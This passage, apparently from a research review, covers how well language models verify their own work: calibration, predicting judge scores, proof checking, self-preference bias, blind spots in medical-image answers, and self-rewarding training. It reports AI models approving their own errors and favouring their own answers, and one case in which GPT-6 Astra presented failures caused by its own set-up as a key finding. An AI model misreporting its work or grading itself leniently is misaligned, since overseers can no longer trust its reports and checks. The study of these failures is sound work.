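On ARC-Challenge, the larger Qwen model became good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The gain on TruthfulQA was small, and the other three models' judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their answer probabilities did. TinyLlama's score is well below chance, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This is what the treaty example would suggest, because a model that has learned a misconception will rate it just as highly when it checks its answer.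 Phalod warns that the two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Phalod asked the smaller Qwen model to "audit" its answer, its AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620 for the same answers. The large gain on ARC-Challenge is partly due to a weak baseline, whose AUROC of 0.555 was barely better than guessing. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, instead of averaging them, often gave a stronger signal than self-verification, and it does not require asking the model a second question.

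DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned from the output of a model trained to reason at length, but asking it about its answers gave worse results on both sets of questions. It had no room to reason before replying, so this result shows only that reasoning training doesn't automatically improve a model's immediate judgment of whether it is right.

### What training on confidence teaches

Training a model to predict its own accuracy usually brings its confidence closer to how often it is right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from this training. They trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right.

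The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, but on other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. Consistency and accuracy often go together, since a model that would choose a different option each time is guessing. But a model can also be consistently wrong. If it would pick option B 95 times out of 100 and the right option is C, its accuracy on that question is at most 5%, but a confidence based on consistency would be close to 95%.

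The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this skill carried over to new subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those they had trained on. Yax and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not teach models to notice their confident errors, which users most need to hear about.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests models without relying on stated confidence. It describes a game in which a model can answer a question itself or delegate it. A model with access to its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test more often than those it got right. But a model could also do this based on how hard each question looks, without using any information about itself.

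Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) press this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass using only cues in the input. In one of the existing tests they re-examined, a model has to predict labels that researchers derived from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In another, a model has to detect whether someone has tampered with its activations, but the models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering from a change to the input text. Singh and colleagues think the models were noticing that something was odd, rather than observing their own internal states.

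A confidence score can be useful even if it is based on how the question looks. But its source matters for the proposal that a model should be its own critic, partly because that proposal assumes a model might have information about its own work that an outside observer lacks. If the model is using only the question and the answer, another model could use them just as well.

### Predicting a judge's marks

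Many requests, such as one for advice on a difficult letter, have no answer that a program can check, so developers commonly have a strong model grade the replies. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict the grades it will get. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored each reply from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After seeing a few examples of the format, Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, predicted the scores better than random guessing would, though its predictions were often too high.

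Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, improves these predictions in a repeating cycle with two parts. In the reinforcement learning part, the model writes a reply and then its own five scores. Its reward combines the judge's opinion of the reply with a term for how well the scores agree:

agreement = (1 − D/9)^γ

D is the average difference between the model's scores and the judge's, and γ is a number greater than 1 that makes large differences count for more. If the model gives itself 9, 9, 9, 5 and 5 and the judge gives 8, 7, 8, 4 and 5, the differences add up to 5, so D is 1. With γ = 2, the agreement is (8/9)², or about 0.79.

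In the other part, the program takes replies the model has written, replaces the model's scores with the judge's and trains the model to produce those scores. It trains only on the score tokens, so that the model learns to grade its replies without being pushed to write them differently. It also picks replies from across the range of scores, because most replies get middling scores and the model would otherwise learn little about very good and very bad ones.

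Agreement with the judge rose on three sets of open-ended requests after 15 cycles and 160 different examples. The comparison method, adapted from an earlier one that rewards calibrated confidence, used about 31 times as many examples.

| Requests | Before training | Comparison method | Self-Evaluation Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
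| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

The gains persisted when other judges scored the replies, so the model hadn't merely learned GPT-5.4's habits. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model had already learned to recognise quality during pre-training and that their method brought out this ability, since 160 examples seem too few to teach it from scratch.

However, a model's predictions can agree closely with a judge's scores without separating better replies from worse ones. If a judge gives five replies 7, 7, 8, 6 and 7 for helpfulness, a model that always predicts 7 is off by only 0.4 on average, but its predictions don't show which reply is best. The flat confidences in the table of ten answers had the same fault. The researchers designed the reward and the sampling to discourage such constant guesses, but the agreement figures alone can't show how well the model ranks its replies.

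The target is also only GPT-5.4's opinion, so a model that predicts its marks perfectly will predict a high mark for any error that GPT-5.4 misses. Using these marks as the target may help explain why the skill transferred between sets of requests, while the models trained by Yax and colleagues could track their accuracy only on familiar subjects. General signs of a good reply, such as clear structure and attention to the request, look much the same across subjects, but knowledge of chemistry doesn't help a model detect its errors about history.

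### Checking mathematical proofs

A proof written in ordinary language falls between the equation and the treaty. The checker doesn't have to invent the argument but must work through every step, and some steps are nearly as hard to verify as they were to find. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models proofs that language models had written for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts had graded each proof, and for most of them the researchers counted only a score of 7 out of 7 as correct.

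The researchers measured six models' balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model accepts correct proofs and how often it rejects flawed ones. The scores were closer than the models' sizes would suggest. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 87.7%, and Qwen3.5-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored lowest at 76.6%. But the smaller models were much less consistent. When asked for a verdict on the same proof three times, they were up to 25% less likely to give the same one each time. More reasoning made all the models more consistent.

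Almost all of the difference in accuracy between the smaller and larger models came from false acceptance. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average. Naik and colleagues read the mistakes and found two common patterns. Sometimes the checker restated the flawed step and approved it. At other times it identified a missing justification, invented one and accepted the proof as if the writer had supplied it, although a checker is supposed to judge the proof as written.

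The results depended heavily on the instructions. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading brought most models' false acceptances close to zero, but the models also rejected many correct proofs. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 became worse overall at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones, and its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the real errors. One of the best made use of the model's bad habit of repairing proofs by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Even the strictest prompt led the model to only 108 of the 140 errors, but a set of 12 prompts found all but a handful. These counts are approximate because a language model had identified the errors in advance, with a correct proof to compare against, and the researchers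 checked only 15 of its 140 descriptions by hand.

One practical method combines 12 verdicts from 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 verdicts are favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. It required 12 model calls per proof but no further training. The model already had much of the ability to find errors, but the usual prompts had failed to bring it out.

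These results are good for a test in which flawed proofs are common, but they would be less impressive for a writer who rarely makes mistakes. If one proof in ten were flawed, accepting every proof would be right 90% of the time, more often than a checker that was 87.7% accurate on both sound and flawed proofs. The models also judged proofs from a fixed collection rather than their own new work, so the results don't show whether they are more lenient towards their own errors.

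### Judgement without an answer key

Researchers, managers and programmers often choose between plans before anyone knows which will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

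Experts often disagree about such proposals, so it was hard to find cases with a reasonably clear answer. The researchers' estimated rate of agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements that a researcher felt strongly about. For the final test, they also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

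The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs luck alone can easily move a score by 10 points, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers.

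The 77% figure is an estimate of how often a different set of researchers would choose the same proposal. It is a fairer target than 100%, but it doesn't show that the researchers were right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it and too little to whether the idea was good.

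*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) studies choices about which direction to take in the middle of a long task. In reinforcement learning terms, the model has to rank action values. The paper reports that giving models more room to reason didn't improve their choices, whether the consequences appeared soon or much later. The models reasoned longest where they were least accurate. The proposed explanation is that the evidence needed to choose well appears only in the later work, so longer reasoning at the time of the choice can't supply it.

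A model's skill at doing the work only partly predicted how well it chose between options. Across 11 models, success on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, explained 39% of the variation in the quality of their choices. For software engineering choices, where one would expect the closest match, the correlation was only 0.37, or about 14% of the variation. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they count against the assumption that a more capable agent will necessarily be better at choosing what to do.

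### Forecasting success and knowing one's limits

An agent may also have to decide whether to attempt a task. If a job pays $100 for success and costs $200 for failure, the agent should accept only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. An agent that believes its chance is 80% when it is actually 50% will expect to make $40 but will lose $50 on average.

Most language models can predict better than chance which tasks they will complete, but they are overconfident. Newer and larger models are not generally better at telling the tasks they will complete from the ones they will fail, though Claude models have shown some improvement. Several leading models become more overconfident as they work through a multi-step task, even though they are gaining information about how it is going. Models trained to reason are no better at these predictions than other models, and are sometimes worse.

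When asked about their abilities in general, recent models err in the opposite direction. In a quick experiment reported in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its small, inexpensive models, gave themselves similar scores. Without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally include a model's name, models could also identify which company's family they belonged to, but not which model they were.

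Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run programs to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and concluded that it must have been released after that date. He suggests that a model's view of itself comes mainly from what people wrote about earlier models, and hardly at all from the millions of difficult tasks it attempted during training.

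This would explain how a model can underrate itself in general and still be overconfident about a particular task. Its general estimate is based on descriptions of weaker predecessors, while its forecast for a task is based on a plan that it has just produced and finds plausible. Neither is based on a record of its own results. Developers could supply one, but the models in Variengien's test had the chance to gather such evidence themselves and made little use of it. Models may therefore need training in how to learn from their own record as well as access to it.

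## Does a model go easier on its own work than on others'?

Models often go easier on their own work. In one test on medical images, all six models were more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even though they weren't told who wrote it. This could be favouritism, but a model that misread an image the first time may well misread it again when checking the answer, and would then approve the same mistake from anyone. Hiding the author's name might prevent favouritism, but it can't stop a model from repeating a misreading.

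### Three reasons to approve a wrong answer

A model may be lenient and accept most answers, whoever wrote them. It may prefer its own style, meaning the wording, structure and length it would have used. Or it may have a blind spot, a gap in knowledge or perception that causes a mistake and also keeps the model from noticing it. The table uses invented numbers to show how each would affect the share of answers a model accepts.

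| | Others' right answers | Own right answers | Others' wrong answers | Own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency only | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Leniency and a preference for its own style | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Leniency and a blind spot | 80% | 80% | 60% | 85% |

If a model judges only its own answers, a high rate of false acceptance could mean that it is lenient with every answer, that it is more lenient with its own, or that its mistakes are unusually convincing. To separate these explanations, researchers can have several models answer the same questions, then have every model judge every answer without being told who wrote it. They can then see which judges are lenient with everyone and which are more lenient with themselves, as long as they account for some models' mistakes being more convincing to every judge.

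Separating style from a blind spot is harder than the table suggests, because knowledge can also make a model accept more of its own right answers than of other models'. It may reject other models' right answers to questions it would have got wrong, and its own right answers include none of these. Rewording the answers would be a cleaner test. If a model accepts its own mistake but rejects the same mistake in another model's words, style is probably the cause.

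### Do models prefer their own writing?

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise text they had written and tended to choose it over other text, a tendency researchers call self-preference. A common explanation, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), is that a judge gives higher marks to text to which it assigns a higher probability. A model assigns high probability to its own writing, so it could favour that writing without recognising it.

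A strong model may also rate its own answers above other models' simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement, which stands in for the answer's true quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 and a rival's 6. If the gold judgement of its own answer is also 8, the two-point lead is no sign of bias. If the gold judgement is 7, the judge has overrated its own answer by one point.

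In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality without paying people to grade every answer. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

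Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if it chose the same answer both times. They compared the result with a baseline from pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own:

bias = share of pairs in which the model chooses its own answer − share in which it chooses a designated answer by another model

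The baseline is 50% for a judge that always makes the same choice in both orders, and lower for one whose choice sometimes changes with the order. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had no clear bias.

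The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its bias, and more accurate judges weren't reliably fairer either. The researchers tested whether each model could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Of the 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest accuracy, 87%, and the largest bias. But each model judged only 100 such pairs, so the differences in accuracy among the best judges could easily be due to chance.

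The control for quality is imperfect. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers, so in some "equal" pairs one answer must have been better. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for about 80% of pairs. The researchers had chosen close cases for this check. Their main results also held when they made the 0.25-point limit stricter or looser.

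The baseline also can't remove the effect of a style that every judge likes, because it measures how a judge treats typical answers by other models. If LongCat-Flash-Chat writes in such a style, it will choose its own answers unusually often even if it has no special preference for itself. Checking whether the other 19 models also favour its answers would help to settle this.

Another way to control for quality is to have a model compare its own work with a person's clearly better version. If the model prefers its own, it can't be choosing on quality. Professional tasks could supply material for this test, because models still fall short on many of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

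Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the 11 tasks in a round of tests published in October. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

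In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the October work on the rubric it would use for an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. In one task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

If researchers asked Fable 5.1 to choose between these two charts and it picked its own, that wouldn't prove that it favours itself. A model that can't see what is wrong with a cluttered chart would prefer that chart no matter who drew it. To find out whether Fable 5.1 favours itself, the researchers would also have to ask it to compare the designer's chart with a similarly cluttered one from another model.

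A model's failure to notice its own mistake can affect a whole project. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. These failures could have revealed the fault in its set-up, but Astra didn't recognise it and presented them as a key finding about the models.

### Do models miss their own mistakes?

The clearest evidence on blind spots comes from *Verification Mirage*. The researchers gave six open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, questions from five datasets of medical images. They then showed each model the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct. A separate model graded the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its grades in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

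The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their right ones, so their approval gave little information about whether an answer was correct. Medical images seem to be an especially hard case, because the share of wrong answers the models accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on the sampled general images.

Much of this is general leniency. The researchers took 255 answers that Phi-4, one of the six models, had accepted, and paired each with a different answer it gave when it tried the question again. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 of the pairs. In 68 of the pairs, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them.

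To find out whether the models were also more lenient with themselves, the researchers had all six judge every wrong answer from all six, without telling them which model had written it. There were 20,394 wrong answers and 122,364 judgements. The researchers then used a statistical model to adjust for some judges being more lenient overall and some wrong answers being more convincing. For every judge, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high depending on the judge.

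These factors multiply the odds of accepting an answer, which are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, rather than the acceptance rate. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' mistakes, its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of about 3.5, or an acceptance rate of 78%. Multiplying by 8.53 gives odds of about 12.8, or 93%.

A general preference for its own answers would make a model more lenient with its right answers as well as its wrong ones. The researchers tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the judges accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by 10.5 percentage points when the answers were right and 17.6 when they were wrong. The extra leniency towards their own mistakes was therefore about 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). It ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4,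 and wasn't significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

Shared knowledge and shared misreadings could explain a good part of both the 10.5 points and the other 7, although nobody reworded the answers to check. As explained earlier, a model's knowledge can make it accept more of its own right answers. The researchers also asked for concise answers, which leave less room for a recognisable style than a page of advice does. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the 10.5 points to style and the other 7 to blind spots.

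Another experiment gives more direct evidence of blind spots. The researchers hid the first answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the mistake or was compatible with it. When they rescored a set of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were correct. Because the first answer was hidden, the models could not have been copying or defending it. This result would be expected if checking a medical image takes nearly the same work as answering the question, which leaves little or no generation-verification gap.

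### Does a fresh start help?

A developer can clear the conversation before asking a model to check its work, so that it doesn't see its earlier reasoning. This may remove some pressure to stay consistent, but it isn't enough. In *Verification Mirage*, the judges started with a fresh conversation and weren't told who wrote the work, yet they still accepted most of their own mistakes. The study didn't compare them with judges that could see the earlier conversation, so it can't show how much the fresh start helped.

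Solving the problem again and comparing the two answers worked even worse. On its own, this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, because the two answers also match when the model repeats a mistake. It was more useful as a second filter after an ordinary check. On one dataset, withdrawing approval whenever the second answer disagreed with the first reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9% and raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 58.2%.

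The researchers marked the relevant part of some images using existing expert annotations, or cropped the images to show only that part, but neither change clearly improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced images with similar ones, the models still accepted about 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, compared with 70% of the correct ones. The models were therefore using the images to some extent, but this did little to help them catch mistakes.

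### Does a different judge help?

Using another model as the judge addresses both self-preference and blind spots, as long as the two models have different weaknesses. Across the 1,200 answers, judges accepted their own mistakes 17.6 points more often than other models' mistakes, so exchanging judges among the six models should reduce false acceptance by roughly that much. It should also reduce the acceptance of right answers by 10.5 points, so balanced accuracy would rise by about 3.5 points.

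That is a useful gain for one extra model call. But if the reduction were the same on the full set of answers, other models would still accept about 53% of the mistakes. They are lenient too, and some medical images are hard for all of them.

The second model also has to be unconnected to the first model's training. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and a judge related to the model that wrote the text may favour the style that the trained model learned from it. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times notes that outsiders can't easily detect it, because most companies don't disclose their training data. The 20-model study may have a related problem, since it tested two of Google's Gemma models and used Google's Gemini to help set the quality scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate a model's preference for its own work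 from a preference for the work of related models.

The most capable model available may also not be the fairest judge, so it is better to test candidates for both accuracy and bias, and to test them again after updates. An independent judge is no help if it can't tell good work from bad, and seven of the 20 models scored below 80% accuracy even on pairs with large differences in quality.

### Tying the verdict to evidence

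The third remedy is to ask the model a narrower question, which may force it to look at something specific. When it has to say whether an answer is correct, it can rely on its general impression.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that favoured their own answers. They asked each model which answer was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer, and took the majority, instead of asking which was better overall. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much smaller for the other three. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing was less effective and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

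MirageCheck, the repair in *Verification Mirage*, goes further by controlling what the model sees at each stage. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted. Suppose a model is asked which organ in a scan contains a bright spot, and it has accepted its answer, "liver".

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Suppose it now says "kidney".
2. In the contrast stage, it sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. It might ask whether the spot lies in the large organ under the diaphragm or in the bean-shaped organ beside the spine.
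3. In the measure stage, it sees the image and this question but neither answer, and writes down what it observes.
4. In the bind stage, it sees the written observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It chooses the answer that the observation supports.

The first answer stays approved only if the model chooses it in the last stage. The second answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote against the first, because the second may also be wrong.

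The table compares this method with ordinary checking and with self-grounded verification, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. The figures are averages over the six models and five datasets. The share of right answers rejected can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
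| Ordinary check | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck reduces false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with self-grounded verification, the strongest alternative tested. Other averages in the same paper imply a reduction of 19.4 points, so the exact size is uncertain. But MirageCheck also rejects more than a third of right answers, nearly twice as many as an ordinary check, and its balanced accuracy is still only about 10 points above chance.

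Rejecting more answers doesn't by itself explain MirageCheck's improvement. On one dataset, randomly withdrawing as many approvals as MirageCheck did lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 55.3%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64.2%. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement either. MirageCheck uses about nine model calls per answer, and in a smaller test, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

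Separating the stages also seems to reduce false acceptance. Removing the contrast stage raised false acceptance from 53.0% to 72.4% on a sample of pathology questions. Letting the model see the two answers while it examined the image raised false acceptance by about 3 points.

A simpler experiment shows that the evidence has to be relevant. The models judged claims that a marked region was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, they gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts, and in some attempts they gave no usable verdict. When the claim was about left or right, telling them the region's true horizontal position raised this to 57%. When they were instead told its vertical position, which was true but irrelevant, they were correct in 44% of attempts.

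MirageCheck can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, since the same model writes the question and examines the image. On MedXpert-QA, the hardest of the five datasets for an ordinary check to judge, MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected so many right ones that its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary check's. The results are encouraging, but they cover only six models, five datasets and one kind of task, and a mathematical proof or a research plan may not offer such a clear visual fact to check.

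The researchers also had models revise their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts. With ordinary checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and 88% of the answers that began wrong received at least one false approval. With MirageCheck, that share fell to 43%, but accuracy finished almost unchanged at 41.3%. The better checks prevented bad feedback from lowering accuracy but did little to help the models find the right answers.

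## Can a model improve by training on its own grades?

In most published tests, training a model on its own grades improves it to some extent, even when another model or an answer key measures the result. Models often approve their own mistakes, but grades don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, then accepts 40 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. About 57% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training the model to write more answers like the accepted ones therefore pushes it towards right answers on average, although 30 of the answers it learns to imitate are wrong.

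### From written principles to self-rewarding

The basic loop is to generate answers, grade them, train the model to prefer the answers with high grades, and repeat. For chatbots, the grades originally came from people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced many of these human judgements with a model's. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model compared two answers and chose the one that better followed a set of written principles. These choices trained a separate preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People no longer had to compare every pair of answers, but they still wrote the principles.

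Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate preference model. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 requests with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had drafted the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round of self-training then had four steps:

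1. A fixed chat model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It explains its reasons first, and the program averages three gradings.
4. The program pairs the answer with the highest grade and the one with the lowest, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

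The newly trained model both answers and grades in the next round, so the judge changes along with the policy.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before self-training, 15.4% after one round, 20.4% after two and 23.0% after three. The gain in the third round was about half that in the second. The model barely improved at mathematics and logical reasoning, perhaps because the five grading criteria reward a helpful style more directly than a correct argument. The training also relied partly on another model, Claude 2, whose comparisons of saved versions of the model determined when each round stopped.

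Later researchers tried to make the grades more consistent from one round to the next, and extended the method to models that read images. They also found that errors in the grades can build up and pull training away from its original aim. In much of the recent work, researchers have therefore looked for tasks where a model's judgement is more dependable, or for other signals to replace the written grade.

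### When grading is easier than answering

Pang and colleagues base their method on the generation-verification gap. They asked models from the FLAN-T5 family to write a sentence using a set of words such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then to judge whether the sentence used them all correctly. Models with 780 million and 3 billion parameters were about 15 percentage points more accurate at judging than at writing. This comparison makes the models look better at judging than they are, because a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time on balanced examples, while a random sentence almost never uses all the words correctly.

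In Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, the model answers questions and a frozen copy of the original model labels each answer correct or incorrect. PPO then trains the model to write answers that the copy labels correct. For summaries, which have no single correct answer, the copy gives a score from 1 to 10.

The researchers tested the 780-million-parameter model on 12 kinds of reasoning problem and scored it against the known answers. Training with self-evaluation raised its average accuracy from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training on the known answers raised it to 43.9%, so self-evaluation achieved a little under half of that improvement. The gains from self-evaluation were uneven. Accuracy on questions about a table of penguins rose from 15.7% to 29.8%, but accuracy at tracking five shuffled objects stayed at about 12%.

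Most of the average gain was available without any training. The original model reached 35.5% accuracy when the researchers sampled 40 answers and took the most common one. The trained model was slightly more accurate than that with a single answer, which takes far less computation per use.

A model can also grade more accurately when someone else specifies what to look for. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and physicians supplied the expert annotations. The model decides whether its reply meets each criterion, and the reward is

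S = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

with results below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −4 for recommending an unsafe drug. A reply that advises emergency care but also recommends the drug earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,000 of the easier conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462. With a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score reached 0.446. When the judge changed along with the model being trained, the score reached 0.486 at the same grading setting and 0.500 at the best one. Qwen had trained on thousands of conversations from the same benchmark, which weakens the comparison with GPT-5.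 Qwen's replies also became longer and less clear, and its communication scores fell.

Before training, Qwen graded its own test replies leniently, giving them an average of 0.288, almost twice GPT-4.1's mark for the same model. Training could still succeed because GRPO compares several replies to the same request, so the judge's discrimination matters more than its calibration. If four replies deserve 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the judge adds 0.15 to each, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the advantages. Uniform leniency therefore does no harm, but leniency towards one kind of reply would teach the model to write more of that kind.

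A single grade for a long reply also doesn't show which parts earned it. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extracts this information from the judge's calculation. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model that answers "True" or "False" to each criterion. The method measures how strongly each token in the reply influenced that verdict, then converts these influences into shares that add up to one. Each token's reward is its share multiplied by the points for the criterion. If a criterion is worth 5 points and a warning about chest pain accounts for 60% of the influence, its tokens together earn 3 points.

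This provides the finer credit that GRPO's group average lacks, without training a second critic. A stronger outside grader scored Llama 3.1 8B at 68.9 on research questions after this training, compared with 65.9 after ordinary GRPO. But the method can't penalize any particular token for an omission. If the reply never mentions chest pain, for example, that criterion just earns nothing. The shares also show which words swayed the judge, and those can include a persuasive but false sentence.

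### Majority votes and certainty

Some methods don't ask the model to grade its answers. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) samples a group of answers to each problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. If the right answer is 15 but seven of 16 attempts answer 12, five answer 15 and four give other numbers, the seven attempts that answered 12 earn the reward and training discourages the five correct ones.

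*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al.) introduces Intuitor, which instead rewards the model for certainty. At each token, Intuitor measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal across all possible tokens. An answer gets a higher reward when the model strongly favours one continuation at each point than when it spreads probability over several.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, compared both methods with training on true answers. They also tested their own method, GMAE, which accounts for chance in the vote. In the example above, a different sample of 16 might have included enough answers of 15 for the same attempt to earn 1 instead of 0. GMAE samples 16 extra answers and averages the result over many possible groups. All the models trained on mathematics problems, and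 the scores are average accuracies on eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

| Model | Untrained | Certainty (Intuitor) | Majority vote (TTRL) | Best version of GMAE | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.9 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
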